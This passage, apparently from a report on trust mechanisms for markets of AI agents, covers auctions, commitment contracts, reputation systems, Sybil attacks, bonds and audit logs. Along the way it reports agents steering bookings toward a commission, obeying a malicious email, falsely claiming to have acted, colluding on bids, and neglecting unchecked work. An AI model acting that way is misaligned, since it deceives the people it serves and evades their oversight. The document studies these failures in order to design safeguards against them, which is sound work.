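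The work grows with the number of bidders times the number of possible prices. In Brandt's example, an ordinary auction with 10 bidders and 15 prices, the auctioneer opens 70 of the 150 encrypted answers. Searching from the other end opens only 19 and keeps the winner's bid secret, but it opens losing bidders' answers. A bidder can also hold up the auction by refusing to supply a key, so Brandt proposes fines for refusing.

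His later protocol goes further by having the bidders compute the price jointly, and only the seller and the winner learn it. Ramchurn and colleagues call this design collusion-proof but say it requires a lot of computation when there are many agents. In *Secure and Private Vickrey Auction Protocols*, Klinger, Lyu and Zhang (2023) also have the participants compute the price jointly. Their computation grows with the square of the number of bidders, so doubling the bidders quadruples the work.

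Joint computation can prevent colluders from exploiting secrets that an auctioneer leaks. It can't detect a deal A and B made before the auction, because B's bid of 200 is correctly encrypted, signed and counted. None of this cryptography affects D, whose bid of 10 is genuine.

### A limit on truthful trade between two parties

The auction's result depends on competition between suppliers. If there is only one supplier, and neither side knows the other's figures, both have a reason to lie. The supplier may exaggerate its cost, and the buyer may claim the translation is worth only 90 to it.

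The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, named after two economists who published it in 1983, states that no rules can fully solve this problem. Suppose the buyer's value and the supplier's cost are independent, each side knows only its own figure, and each figure may fall anywhere within a known range. If the two ranges overlap, no set of rules can satisfy all four of these conditions:

- The parties trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the supplier's cost, and only then.
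- Each party does best by reporting its figure truthfully if the other does.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to add money.

A fixed price of 100 meets the last three conditions. Each side says whether it accepts, and has no reason to lie. But if the translation is worth 95 to the buyer and costs the supplier 70, the buyer refuses, and the two miss a trade that would have produced a total gain of 25.

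Another rule meets the first three conditions. Whenever the buyer's reported value exceeds the supplier's reported cost, they trade, the buyer pays that cost, and the supplier receives that value. Neither party can improve its own payment by lying. With a value of 130 and a cost of 70, the buyer pays 70 and the supplier receives 130, so an outsider must contribute 60, the entire surplus from the trade.

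One way to prove the theorem is to show that no other efficient and truthful rule avoids this shortfall. Efficiency and truthfulness together fix how each party's average gain varies with its own value or cost, so such rules can differ only by a flat fee or bonus for each side. Suppose the buyer's value and the supplier's cost both range from 50 to 150. A buyer who values the translation at 50 never trades, and neither does a supplier whose cost is 150. Any fee would make them stay away, so fees can't cover the shortfall.

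Two well-designed agents bargaining over a price will therefore sometimes walk away from a worthwhile deal, unless someone subsidises them or forces them to take part. The theorem doesn't apply where a worthwhile trade is certain. If everyone knows that the supplier's cost lies between 50 and 90 and the buyer's value between 110 and 150, a fixed price of 100 always works. The theorem also assumes that the supplier delivers what it agreed to, so solving the problem of junk translations would not remove this difficulty.

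### Binding commitments between AI agents

A commitment device restricts what a party can do later so that others can rely on its promise. *Conditional Recall* (2025) traces the idea to Thomas Schelling, who showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage. It also describes Moshe Tennenholtz's work on program equilibrium, in which agents commit to source code and read each other's programs before they interact.

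For example, the buyer and the supplier could each submit a program that keeps its side of the bargain if the other program is identical and otherwise refuses to trade. Neither could gain by submitting a program that cheats, because the other party's program would refuse to trade. This fails when a party can't inspect all of the other's code or when the code can change after inspection. Both problems are serious for an agent built on a large language model.

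Contracts that transfer money according to what each party does are less demanding. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on six language models in four games where each player gains by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. In one, the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A player that defects against a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. If a contract makes a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of 0. Cooperating then earns more whatever the other player does.

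Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points. The models proposed contracts and voted on them, and could refuse the winning one. On a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates fully), the average payoff was 0.07 without any mechanism, 0.80 with contracts, and 0.70 when players could delegate their move to a mediator whose plan everyone knew in advance. When the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned most, the average payoff rose to almost 1 under both mechanisms and fell to 0.02 without any.

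This is good evidence that language-model agents can use enforceable contracts. But the game software recorded each player's move and transferred the points automatically. In the translation trade, someone would first have to establish whether the supplier had cooperated.

### Contracts that require a proof

Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose to enforce an agreement before each action instead of punishing breaches afterwards. Their system works like this:

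1. The parties write down conditions that must hold at every moment, a goal that releases the payment, and a deadline.
2. The agent works inside a closed environment called the Airlock, which holds the escrow and any sensitive documents. The agent can act on the outside world only through the tools in the contract.
3. Before each action, the agent supplies a formal proof that every condition will still hold, whatever result the tool returns.
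4. A small program checks the proof, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct.
5. When the agent proves that it has reached the goal, the Airlock pays it without asking the client. If the deadline comes first, the Airlock refunds the client.

In the worked example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of 2,000 euros. The agent may send the passport only to the consulate and may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the hotel's rating is 5, so no valid proof exists and the booking fails. The Airlock also blocks the agent when it tries to send the passport elsewhere because of a malicious email, and when it tries to claim its fee before the visa arrives. The checker doesn't need to determine why the agent made any of these attempts.

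The automatic payment prevents the buyer from rejecting good work, because the family can't veto the payment once the agent has proved the goal. An ordinary permission that allows payments of up to 1,000 euros won't keep an agent within a budget of 2,000 euros if the agent can pay three times. Under this approach, the agent must prove that each payment, including possible fees, keeps the total within the budget.

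Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the conditions hold even for a malicious agent, but the proof is only about the system's records. The conditions protect the family only if they cover what the family cares about and the records are accurate. If a hotel adds a charge that its booking tool doesn't report, the records could show that the family is within its budget when it has overspent.

The hotel rating comes from an "expert", a fixed model with a fixed prompt whose verdict the parties agree to accept. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that a hotel could write its description to win a good rating. A translation contract would need a similar expert, and a supplier could write text that scores well but misleads a Finnish lawyer. The paper also leaves open whether agents can find the proofs in time and whether the system costs less than other safeguards.

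### Which promises can a program verify?

Before work starts, a check can catch some promises that an agent can't keep. In *Empty Commitments*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) study agents that promise a later action they have no means of carrying out. For example, a chatbot that runs only when the user writes might promise a reminder tomorrow. Their checker extracts the promise from the agent's reply and compares it with the agent's tools, memory, and ability to run again later.

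The test used 293 requests. With no tools and no information about when they would run, four small open-weight models made an impossible promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of their replies. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model, failed in 4.4%, although it also judged the replies. Even when the right tool was available, every model sometimes made the promise without calling it. The checker looks only for a call to a suitable tool, so a reminder set for the wrong day would pass.

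In the translation trade, a program could verify some of the supplier's promises completely and others only in part.

| Promise | What a program can verify |
|---|---|
| "I will spend no more than 100 of your money." | The whole promise, if every payment goes through the program |
| "I will show your document to nobody else." | The whole promise, if the supplier has no other channel to the outside |
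| "I will send a file by Friday." | That a file arrived on time, but not that it is a translation |
| "I will start work at nine tomorrow." | Beforehand, whether the supplier can run at that time |
| "I will deliver a good translation." | That an appointed judge approved the text |
| "This job costs me 70." | Nothing, unless the program can see reliable cost records |

Work with an exact answer is much easier to verify. If the buyer had hired an agent to find the prime factors of a large number, a program could multiply the factors and check the result. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes this kind of trade, in which a contract on a blockchain verifies a cryptographic proof of a computation and releases the payment. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) explains that such contracts can't assess the meaning of complex outputs by themselves, and suggests using an AI judge that returns a pass or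 a fail. The contract can then verify that the judge returned a pass, but the buyer has to rely on the judge's assessment of the work.

Enforceable promises can also help agents cheat outsiders. Suppliers A and B, for example, could use an enforceable contract to guarantee that B will bid 200 and that A will pay B its share of the extra 15. Ciliberto and colleagues warn that credible commitments can sustain harmful coordination, and suggest requiring extra approval or disclosure for some contracts.

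## Does reputation keep admitted agents honest?

The supplier in the translation trade cheats because it loses nothing afterwards. Suppose instead that the buyer needs a translation every period and never hires the supplier again after one worthless text. Honest work then earns the supplier 30 in every period, while cheating earns 90 once.

Which is worth more depends on the discount factor δ, the value the supplier puts today on one unit of next period's income. Honest work in every period from now on is worth

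30 + 30δ + 30δ² + … = 30/(1 − δ)

which reaches 90 when δ is 2/3. Honesty therefore pays if the supplier values next period's income at two thirds or more of this period's. At a factor of 0.9, the honest relationship is worth 300.

Like impatience, the risk that trading will end lowers the factor. If the buyer has a one-in-five chance of going out of business before the next trade, the supplier should multiply its factor by 0.8. The argument fails if both sides know which trade will be the last. The supplier has no reason to be honest in that trade, so the buyer won't hire it. The trade before it then becomes the last one, and the same reasoning rules out every earlier trade in turn.

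### Reports that reach strangers

Most pairs of agents in an open system will not meet every month. Suppose the supplier's factor is 0.9 per month, but each buyer needs only one translation a year. The factor between two trades with the same buyer is then 0.9¹², or about 0.28, so the honest relationship is worth only 42 and the supplier does better to take the 90.

Suppose there are twelve such buyers, one for each month, and they tell each other what they received. If none will hire a supplier that has cheated another, the supplier again has one trade a month to lose, and honesty is again worth 300. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, distinguish repetition, which gives people a reason to treat partners well when they will meet them again, from reputation, which extends that reason to partners they have never met.

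A reputation mechanism, the main example of soft security, collects reports of agents' past conduct and shows them to future partners.

The reports don't have to be complete. At a factor of 0.9, the supplier's future honest trades are worth 270 today. Cheating once gains it 60, so cheating stops paying when the chance of losing that future business is at least 60/270 = 22%. For a less patient supplier, with a factor of 0.7, future trades are worth only 70, and the chance has to be at least 86%.

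A supplier loses a future customer for cheating only if the victim reports it and the next buyer checks. If half of all victims report and 40% of later buyers check, the supplier loses on average only 20% of its future business, and cheating is profitable even at a factor of 0.9.

Victims have reasons not to report bad behaviour. Friedman and Resnick say that eBay's founder urged users to post negative feedback when a seller deserved it, apparently because users feared getting a bad rating in return. They also describe a buyer who, after an accidental mix-up, received a cheque for more than he had paid and a request not to post a negative comment. The seller clearly cared about its record, and protected it partly by compensating the buyer and partly by paying him not to complain publicly.

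### What a new name has to cost

All of this assumes that buyers recognise the supplier. Suppose instead that it can return under a new name, and that buyers treat newcomers exactly like established suppliers. The supplier cheats, gains an extra 60, and pays some cost *c* next period to re-enter. Today that cost is worth δ*c*, so cheating stops paying only when

*c* ≥ 60/δ

At a factor of 0.9, a new name has to cost at least about 67. If it costs less, even perfect reporting won't keep the supplier honest, because the supplier can take a new name and leave the bad reports attached to the old one.

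People were escaping bad reputations online by moving to new groups long before software agents could. Friedman and Resnick describe a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder to win sympathy in an internet support group. When the members found her out, she moved to another group with a different story, and then to another.

Honest newcomers would also have to pay the fee of 67. A supplier that expects to stay in the market would still gain 300 − 67 = 233. One that wants only two jobs would earn 30 now and 27 next period in present value. That total of 57 is less than the fee, so the supplier stays out, even though both of its customers would have gained from hiring it.

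### The price honest newcomers pay

If new names are free, established members can still discourage people from changing names by treating newcomers badly. Friedman and Resnick analyse this in a model of a large population. In each round, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or defect. Two cooperators get 1 point each, two defectors get nothing, and a lone defector gets 2 while its partner loses 1. After each round, a fixed share of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up the full history of every name, but nobody can tell a real newcomer from an old player with a new name.

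If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation. Players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and cooperate with everyone else. The rule fails if players can change names whenever they like, because a player can defect and come back as a newcomer.

A much harsher rule works in theory. Once anyone has defected, everybody defects for good, so nobody gains by defecting first, whatever name they use. But one malicious player or one accidental defection ends cooperation for the whole population, and in a large population somebody defects by accident almost at once.

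In Friedman and Resnick's alternative, a newcomer that meets a veteran with a clean record cooperates, and the veteran sometimes defects. A veteran that cheated and changed its name would be treated as a newcomer again. If one player in ten leaves each round, veterans have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers for this threat to deter cheating. A newcomer then averages slightly less than 0 points in its first round, compared with 1 point under full cooperation.

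The overall loss is modest. If α is the share of players who leave each round, the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α)

which is about 0.95 when α is one in ten. Over a lifetime, each player loses about half of what one cooperative round would have earned.

Their main theorem is that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. It applies when the population is large, mistakes are rare but do happen, and fewer than three in ten players leave each round. According to the proof, veterans must expect to gain enough more than newcomers to make a good name worth keeping, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to transfer value from newcomers to veterans. Making newcomers start with small, low-value deals also creates a gap, but it wastes the value of the larger deals they could have made.

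Newcomers to real markets face these dues in different forms. Friedman and Resnick report that new sellers on eBay may have to accept lower prices, and that new buyers may have to wait for their cheques to clear. When people traded cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation sent their card first.

In the translation trade, a newcomer might have to do its first job for 33 instead of 100. An honest newcomer loses 37 on that job and earns 30 on each later one. A cheat that sends junk under a new name every time earns 33 − 10 = 23 per trade. If each trade is valued at 0.9 times the one before it, both strategies are worth about 233 in total, so a smaller price cut on the first job would make cheating more profitable.

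### Fees, and one name for each person

An entry fee is simpler than dues, but a single fee rarely suits everyone. Friedman and Resnick imagine a game in which rich players value money a hundred times less than poor players do. If one player in ten leaves each round, a fee of about 1.1 points deters a poor player from cheating and re-entering. Deterring a rich player takes a fee of about 111 points, which would drive out the poor, because a poor player's whole career is worth only 10. An agent market would probably have the same problem, because a fee high enough to restrain a large company could exclude a translator with one agent.

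Their preferred solution is a name that nobody can replace. An intermediary gives each person at most one identifier for each market, without learning which one it is. Friedman and Resnick explain the method with an envelope and carbon paper:

1. A participant writes down a new identifier, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with their real signature.
2. The intermediary checks the signature and makes sure that this person has never asked for an identifier in this market before.
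3. It signs the envelope without opening it. The carbon paper copies its signature onto the sheet inside.
4. The participant opens the envelope and shows the signed identifier to others in the market.

In practice the identifier is a public key. The participant hides it by multiplying it by a random number that they can later remove. The intermediary could still guess who owns a key by watching which key appears in the market soon after a request, so participants should wait a random time before using theirs.

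Using such an identifier is optional. But if everyone else uses one, a supplier with an ordinary name signals to buyers that it wants to be able to disappear, and they can refuse to deal with it. The scheme gives honest newcomers full cooperation from the first trade while keeping their real names private.

Reputation needs an intermediary that can tell people apart. For software agents, the intermediary has to tell operators apart, but a company that sets up five subsidiaries might obtain five identifiers.

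### One party posing as many

Douceur argues in *The Sybil Attack* that it is practically impossible, on a large scale, for a market's members to replace such an intermediary by checking each other. In a Sybil attack, one party uses many identities. It can use them to escape a bad record, as the supplier did above, and to write good reports about itself.

Without a central authority, a buyer can test identities itself or rely on identities it has already accepted. The only way for two strangers to prove to it that they are different is to do something that one party could not do alone. The buyer could give each a puzzle that takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check, and demand both answers within a minute. Douceur shows how this fails:

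- An attacker with 1,000 times the computing power of the weakest member the market wants to admit can pass as 1,000 members.
- If the buyer does not test everyone at the same moment, even a weak attacker can pass as any number of members, by solving one puzzle after another.
- If the buyer accepts anyone whom ten accepted members vouch for, ten conspirators can vouch for as many invented members as they like. One attacker with enough computing power to pose as the ten can do the same.
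- If the members run their tests at different times, an attacker can show a different identity to each group of ten. With 1,000 honest members, that yields 100 identities, all properly vouched for.

The attack fails only if all members have nearly equal resources, they test everyone at the same time, and more members must vouch for an identity than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system. Equal resources look especially unrealistic for agents, since some operators have a laptop and others have a data centre.

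Some systems implicitly depend on a central authority. Douceur discusses a storage network that identified its members partly by their internet addresses, which a central body ultimately allocates. He warns that a change to how addresses work could remove this protection even if the network's software stayed the same.

### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

If a market simply averages its ratings, a supplier with 1,000 invented customers can give itself any score it wants. The EigenTrust algorithm, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed for file sharing, gives more weight to reports from agents that themselves have good reputations. It works as follows:

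1. Each agent counts its good experiences with every other agent and subtracts the bad ones. Negative totals become zero.
2. It divides these totals by their sum, so that everyone has exactly one unit of trust to hand out. No agent can gain influence by claiming a million good experiences.
3. The algorithm starts with all the trust on a few agents that the designers already know to be honest.
4. In each round, every agent passes its trust on to others in the proportions from step 2. A fixed share *a* of all trust goes back to the pre-trusted agents instead.
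5. The rounds continue until the scores stop changing.

As a formula, agent *i*'s new score is

*tᵢ* = (1 − *a*)(*c*₁ᵢ*t*₁ + *c*₂ᵢ*t*₂ + … + *c*ₙᵢ*t*ₙ) + *apᵢ*

where *cⱼᵢ* is the share of *j*'s trust that goes to *i*, and *pᵢ* is *i*'s share of the pre-trust.

Take four agents. A is pre-trusted, and B is honest. X and Y are partners who praise only each other, and Y has never done any work. A has had three good jobs from B and one from X, so it gives B 75% of its trust and X 25%. B gives all of its trust to A. With *a* at 20%, the scores develop like this:

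| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 20% | 68% | 38.5% |
| B | 0% | 60% | 12% | 23.1% |
| X | 0% | 20% | 4% | 21.4% |
| Y | 0% | 0% | 16% | 17.1% |

In round 2, for example, A receives 80% of B's 60%, which is 48%, plus the 20% that always returns to it.

If X had never done its one good job for A, no trust would have reached the pair, and both would have scored zero no matter how highly they rated each other. That job gave them a combined 38.5% of all trust. Without the share that returns to A, they would eventually have had all of it, because trust that reached the pair would never have left.

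Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust in a simulated network where malicious members sent bad files. When these members made up 40% of the network and rated each other highly, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest members also sent bad files by mistake 5% of the time, so EigenTrust prevented most of the bad downloads it could.

Malicious members did better when they hid their nature. In a network with 20 malicious members and 53 good ones, malicious members that each mixed good files with bad did the most harm when they sent good files half the time, which made 28% of downloads bad. They did better still by dividing the work, as X and Y do. Some sent only good files and passed the trust they earned to partners that sent only bad ones. For every 500 good files they sent, this produced about 5,000 bad downloads, twice as many as when each member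 sent both kinds.

Newcomers start with a score of zero in EigenTrust, so cheats gain nothing by returning under a new name. But honest newcomers need some way to earn a score. When the simulated members always chose the source with the highest score, one member ended up serving nearly every request it could answer. Early luck determined which one, and it was different in each run. Kamvar and colleagues therefore had members choose sources at random, with probability proportional to their scores, and gave agents with a score of zero a 10% chance of selection.

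That 10% makes a Sybil attack possible. An attacker can fill the pool of unknown members with thousands of identities, each of which sends one bad file and vanishes. Honest newcomers would then almost never be chosen. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, such as reading distorted text. An agent market can hardly use that test, because its legitimate members are also computers.

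### Paying for truthful reports

EigenTrust assumes that agents that provide good files also report honestly, but competing suppliers have reasons not to. Jurca and Faltings point out in *Towards Incentive-Compatible Reputation Management* that a report helps the reporter's rivals, that praising another agent lowers the reporter's relative standing, and that a false complaint raises it.

Their remedy is a group of broker agents that buy and sell reports. Before a trade, an agent pays a broker for its partner's record. Afterwards, it can sell the broker a report that records only whether the partner cooperated or cheated. The broker pays only if the report matches the next one about the same partner.

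Suppose the supplier does honest work with probability *p*. It behaves the same way in two trades in a row with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

The probability that two truthful reports about the same supplier match is never less than one half. For a supplier that is honest 90% of the time, it is 82%. If others report truthfully and a match pays 5, an agent that always tells the truth earns an average of 4.10 per report, and one that always reports the opposite earns 0.90. The brokers set the price of a record equal to the average payment for a report, so truthful reporters break even over time and liars lose money.

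Jurca and Faltings simulated 10,000 trading agents and ten brokers. Cooperative agents grew richer than cheats, and agents that consulted records grew richer than those that ignored them. When 1% of the agents were made to lie in their reports, the liars ended up poorer than the rest.

The averages hide a problem with the most useful reports. If a buyer receives junk from a supplier known to be honest 90% of the time, it can still expect the next report on that supplier to be favourable. It therefore has a 10% chance of payment if it truthfully reports the junk and a 90% chance if it falsely reports good work. Jurca and Faltings avoid this problem by assuming that the supplier will behave next time as it did this time. That assumption is more plausible for a supplier with no record. If the buyer had no idea how honest the supplier was, receiving junk should raise its estimate of the chance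 of another cheat to about two in three, which makes a truthful report more likely to be paid than a false one.

The scheme also assumes that most agents report truthfully. Jurca and Faltings calculate how false reports change suppliers' scores. A supplier that is honest 90% of the time scores 74% if 20% of the reports about it state the opposite of what happened. That is below the 77% at which hiring pays in the translation trade, so buyers would turn away a supplier worth hiring. If the liars report at random instead, the supplier scores 82% and buyers still hire it. When half of all agents report the opposite of the truth, every supplier scores 50%, and when more than half do, cheats score higher than honest suppliers.

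The payments make lying expensive for an isolated liar, but a group that controls consecutive reports can profit from it, because the brokers pay for agreement between reports and have no other way to check them. If every customer agrees to report good work whatever happens, each report matches the next and earns 5, compared with the 4.10 that truthful reporters earn. An agent that then truthfully reports junk gets nothing. A party with several identities can do this alone by filing two false reports in a row, so that the second confirms the first.

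### What a good name was worth on eBay

The best experiment on whether buyers respond to reputation was done with human buyers. In *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006), an established dealer in vintage postcards with a very good record sold matched pairs of lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new seller identity. The goods and the seller were the same, so the difference in price came from the name. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity more, by 8.1% of the selling price.

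That shows that a good record is worth money, and it measures how much a new seller loses by not having one yet. It doesn't show that the record made anyone more honest, since one honest dealer ran all the identities.

If the translation trade had a gap of that size, customers would pay a newcomer 8.1 less than an established supplier, and a supplier that cheated and started again would lose 8.1 on each trade until it had rebuilt its record. At a factor of 0.9, those losses would outweigh the extra 60 from cheating only if rebuilding took 17 trades or more. The comparison is rough, because a postcard dealer's gain from cheating may be quite different, but it suggests that a premium of a few per cent deters cheating only where a good reputation takes a long time to earn.

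Bad ratings seem to have mattered less than one would expect. *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2003), an earlier working paper from the same project, also compared new identities that had one or two negative ratings with new identities that had none. The negative ratings had no effect on prices, even though these sellers had few positive ones. Buyers may already have discounted all newcomers so heavily that a negative rating made no further difference. However, Friedman and Resnick cite two studies of ordinary eBay sales in which negative comments lowered prices for at least some kinds of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect.

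### A good record and one large fraud

A supplier with a perfect record on small jobs may still cheat on a big one. Suppose it has delivered fifty good translations at 100 each, earning a profit of 30 on each. A buyer then offers it a contract that pays 1,000 and costs 700 to do properly or 100 to do badly. Honest work earns 570, made up of 300 from the contract and 270 from future trades at a discount factor of 0.9. Cheating earns 900, so a supplier that maximizes profit would cheat. Building the record cost it nothing, because it made a profit on every small job.

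The extra gain from cheating grows with the size of the job, while the value of the future business stays the same. A supplier that stands to lose 270 stays honest on jobs up to four and a half times the usual size, or a price of up to 450. A careful buyer would therefore compare the size of the job with what the supplier stands to lose, and would split a large contract into parts and pay for them one at a time.

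A score that only counts successes hides this danger. After the fraud, 50 of the supplier's 51 jobs are still good, a record of 98%. EigenTrust has the same weakness. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't deal with a member that sends a virus in one file out of every hundred, since the other 99 keep its score high. They considered this tolerable in networks where people mostly swap music and films, but it is less tolerable among agents that handle payments. Weighting each report by the value of the job would help, although a supplier with several identities could then give itself good ratings for large contracts that never existed.

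The calculation also assumes that the supplier plans to stay. A supplier that intends to leave has no future trades to protect and gains by cheating on jobs of any size. Friedman and Resnick mention a possible remedy from the economist Steven Tadelis. If a departing supplier can privately sell its name, cheating would destroy the name's value, so the supplier has a reason to behave well until it leaves. However, the new owner may be a worse translator, and its first customers will not know that the name has changed hands.

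### Reputation among language-model agents

Several of these problems recur in new forms with language-model agents. Customers' agents in Magentic Marketplace often took the first offer, and buyers that do this weaken reputation's deterrent effect for everyone. An operator can instruct its own agent to check records before paying, but it can't instruct other operators' agents to do the same.

Other work is more encouraging. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) cites studies in which gossip between agents, or filtering out badly behaved ones, kept cooperation stable even though the agents had incomplete information and the feedback contained errors. It also warns that, under a single overall score, an agent that works in many fields can earn its reputation in one and exploit it in another. For example, a supplier with hundreds of good business letters might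 use that score to win a job in legal Finnish. The paper proposes separate scores for separate topics, although each score then rests on fewer reports, and a supplier starts with a newcomer's disadvantages in every field it enters.

Public registries on blockchains make reports available across marketplaces and protect them from alteration, even when the reports are false. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, argue that a blockchain can turn reputation updates into records that different organisations can verify. They also stress that it cannot determine by itself whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information true.

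The number of agents on such a registry is a poor guide to how many independent parties use it, because one operator may hold many of the identities that Xiong and colleagues counted under ERC-8004. Douceur's argument applies to the reviewers as much as to the agents they review. A useful measurement would count the separate operators who had written reviews and the reviews that followed a real payment.

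### When the operator replaces the model

A supplier keeps its record, like its certificate, when its operator changes the model. Suppose a supplier has done 95 good jobs out of 100, and its operator then switches to a cheaper model that gets only 60% of jobs right. Each buyer now loses 22 on average (130 × 0.6 − 100 = −22), but the supplier's success rate on record falls slowly. After 20 more jobs it is still 89%. It takes about 107 jobs to drop below 77%, and by then buyers have lost more than 2,300 in total.

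This needn't involve dishonesty, since the operator may believe the new model is better. Zhang and colleagues observe that EigenTrust and similar systems assume fairly stable identities and don't directly address agents whose code changes or behavior drifts.

Counting only recent jobs shortens the delay. At the time of the EigenTrust paper, eBay's score covered the previous six months. If buyers looked only at the supplier's last 20 jobs, its record would reflect only the new model once that model had done 20 jobs. But 20 jobs are a small sample, so honest suppliers would more often look bad by chance, and a cheat's worst report would disappear after only 20 more jobs.

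Another option is to attach the record to the exact model and instructions, and to start a new record whenever attestation detects a change in either. Buyers would then never rely on jobs that a different model did. But a supplier that updates its model every month would be a newcomer every month. At 67 in dues per update and 30 in profit per job, it would need more than two jobs a month to cover the dues, and it might delay improving its model to avoid them.

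The choice depends on what the buyer wants to learn from the record. The operator receives the profits and decides whether to cut corners, so a history of cheating should stay on the operator's record whenever the model changes. Skill in legal Finnish depends largely on the model, so evidence of that skill should expire when the model is replaced. Zhang and colleagues propose linking the responsible user, the agent's code and a blockchain identity that others can hold to account, which would let a market keep both kinds of record. After an update, the supplier would have to prove its skill again on a few test documents, but buyers could still see whether its operator had cheated anyone before.

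## Can monitoring and penalties secure good conduct?

A supplier that plans to leave the market has no future customers to lose, so a bad record doesn't deter it. A bond, which is a deposit that an agent forfeits if it is found to have misbehaved, might deter it because somebody else already holds the money. Suppose the marketplace in the translation trade demands a bond from the supplier and sends some of the finished work to a reviewer.

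The economist Gary Becker set out the reasoning in 1968, when he treated crime as a choice that people make by weighing the gain against the likely punishment. For the supplier, whose extra gain from cheating is 60, it gives the condition used earlier, with *q* the chance of a penalty and *L* its size:

*qL* ≥ 60

If the reviewer catches one worthless translation in four, the bond has to be at least 60/0.25 = 240.

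In this formula, doubling the bond deters misconduct as much as doubling the number of checks. It also seems less burdensome, because every check takes a reviewer's time, while an honest supplier gets its bond back. But reviewers make mistakes and many suppliers can't afford a large bond, which are both problems for a marketplace that checks rarely and punishes hard.

### What false alarms cost honest suppliers

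Suppose the reviewer also wrongly condemns 2% of good translations. Call this rate *f*. Honest work now earns 30 − *fL* on average and cheating earns 90 − *qL*, so the condition becomes

(*q* − *f*)*L* ≥ 60

The bond rises to 60/0.23, or about 261. An honest supplier forfeits it once in 50 deals, which reduces its average profit per deal by about 5, from 30 to 25. It could raise its price by 5 to make up for this, and the buyer would still gain 25.

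This is tolerable, but the cost climbs quickly for frauds that are harder to detect. A supplier might sell the buyer's document to a competitor, for example, or mistranslate one clause in a long contract. With false alarms still at 2%:

| Chance of catching a cheat | Bond needed | Honest supplier's average loss per deal |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 261 | 5 |
| 10% | 750 | 15 |
| 6% | 1,500 | 30 |
| 4% | 3,000 | 60 |
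| 2% | No bond is enough | – |

If the reviewer catches 6% of cheats and wrongly rejects 2% of good work, honest suppliers make no profit, and if it catches fewer cheats, they leave. With these payoffs, a bond can deter cheats and keep honest suppliers only if the reviewer is more than three times as likely to reject bad work as good work. More accurate reviewing helps far more than a bigger bond. When the reviewer catches 4% of cheats, cutting false alarms from 2% to 0.2% lowers the required bond from 3,000 to about 1,580 and the honest supplier's expected loss from 60 to about 3.

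Monitoring also changes where an agent puts its effort. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that a rational agent will prioritize and devote more resources to the goals it is accountable for, to avoid sanctions. By the same logic, it will neglect whatever nobody checks. If the reviewer always reads just the first ten pages of a translated 90-page contract, a supplier that cares only about profit will translate only those pages well. The reviewer should therefore choose the pages at random, after delivery.

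### Agents with nothing to lose

A penalty can't exceed what the supplier has. If the supplier can put up only 100, the marketplace has to catch at least 60% of cheats, even with no false alarms. If the supplier can put up only 50, catching every cheat isn't enough. If a check that always detects junk costs 20, checking a quarter of all jobs costs 5 per trade and checking 60% costs 12, so suppliers with little money are more expensive to police. *Intelligent AI Delegation* makes the related point that, in high-stakes work, the cost of rigorous monitoring may make a human cheaper than an AI agent.

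The marketplace can reduce the deposit by holding back the buyer's payment until the review is over. A supplier caught cheating then loses the payment of 100 as well as the deposit, so a deposit of 140 is enough. But an honest supplier must cover the work's cost of 70 before being paid.

The shortage of money is worse for software agents because one agent can serve many customers at once. Suppose a supplier with a single bond of 240 cheats two buyers on the same day and gains an extra 120. The reviewer has a 1 − 0.75² = 44% chance of catching at least one fraud, so the expected loss is 105, and cheating is profitable again. The supplier therefore needs a separate bond for each open job, and with 50 open jobs it would have to lock up 12,000.

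A marketplace can fine an agent that has left a deposit, and a court can fine the company that runs the agent. *The Agent Economy* therefore goes too far when it claims that nobody can shame or imprison an agent, or fine it "in any meaningful way", and concludes that smart contracts are the only means of enforcement.

A buyer can also learn from a bond before any check takes place. A bond of 261 costs an honest supplier about 5 per deal on average, but it costs one that always cheats about 65, so a supplier that offers to post it is more likely to be honest. However, an honest supplier with no savings can't post the bond, and the buyer may mistake its poverty for bad intentions.

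### What an audit record can show

Before anyone forfeits a bond, somebody has to show what happened. Agents can keep logs that are hard to alter afterwards. A common design works like this:

1. The supplier's software writes an entry, such as "document received, 09:02", and signs it.
2. Each new entry includes a digest of the previous one. If someone later changes an old entry, its digest no longer matches the one stored in the next entry.
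3. At intervals, the supplier sends the latest digest to an outsider, such as the marketplace. Without this step, the supplier could rewrite the whole log and compute new digests to match.

The log proves what the supplier's software recorded and that nobody has changed the record since the outsider received the digest, but the record itself may be false. For example, a script may write "human editor approved the text, 96 out of 100" when no editor has read the text. The log may also be incomplete, because the digests protect only the events that the software recorded.

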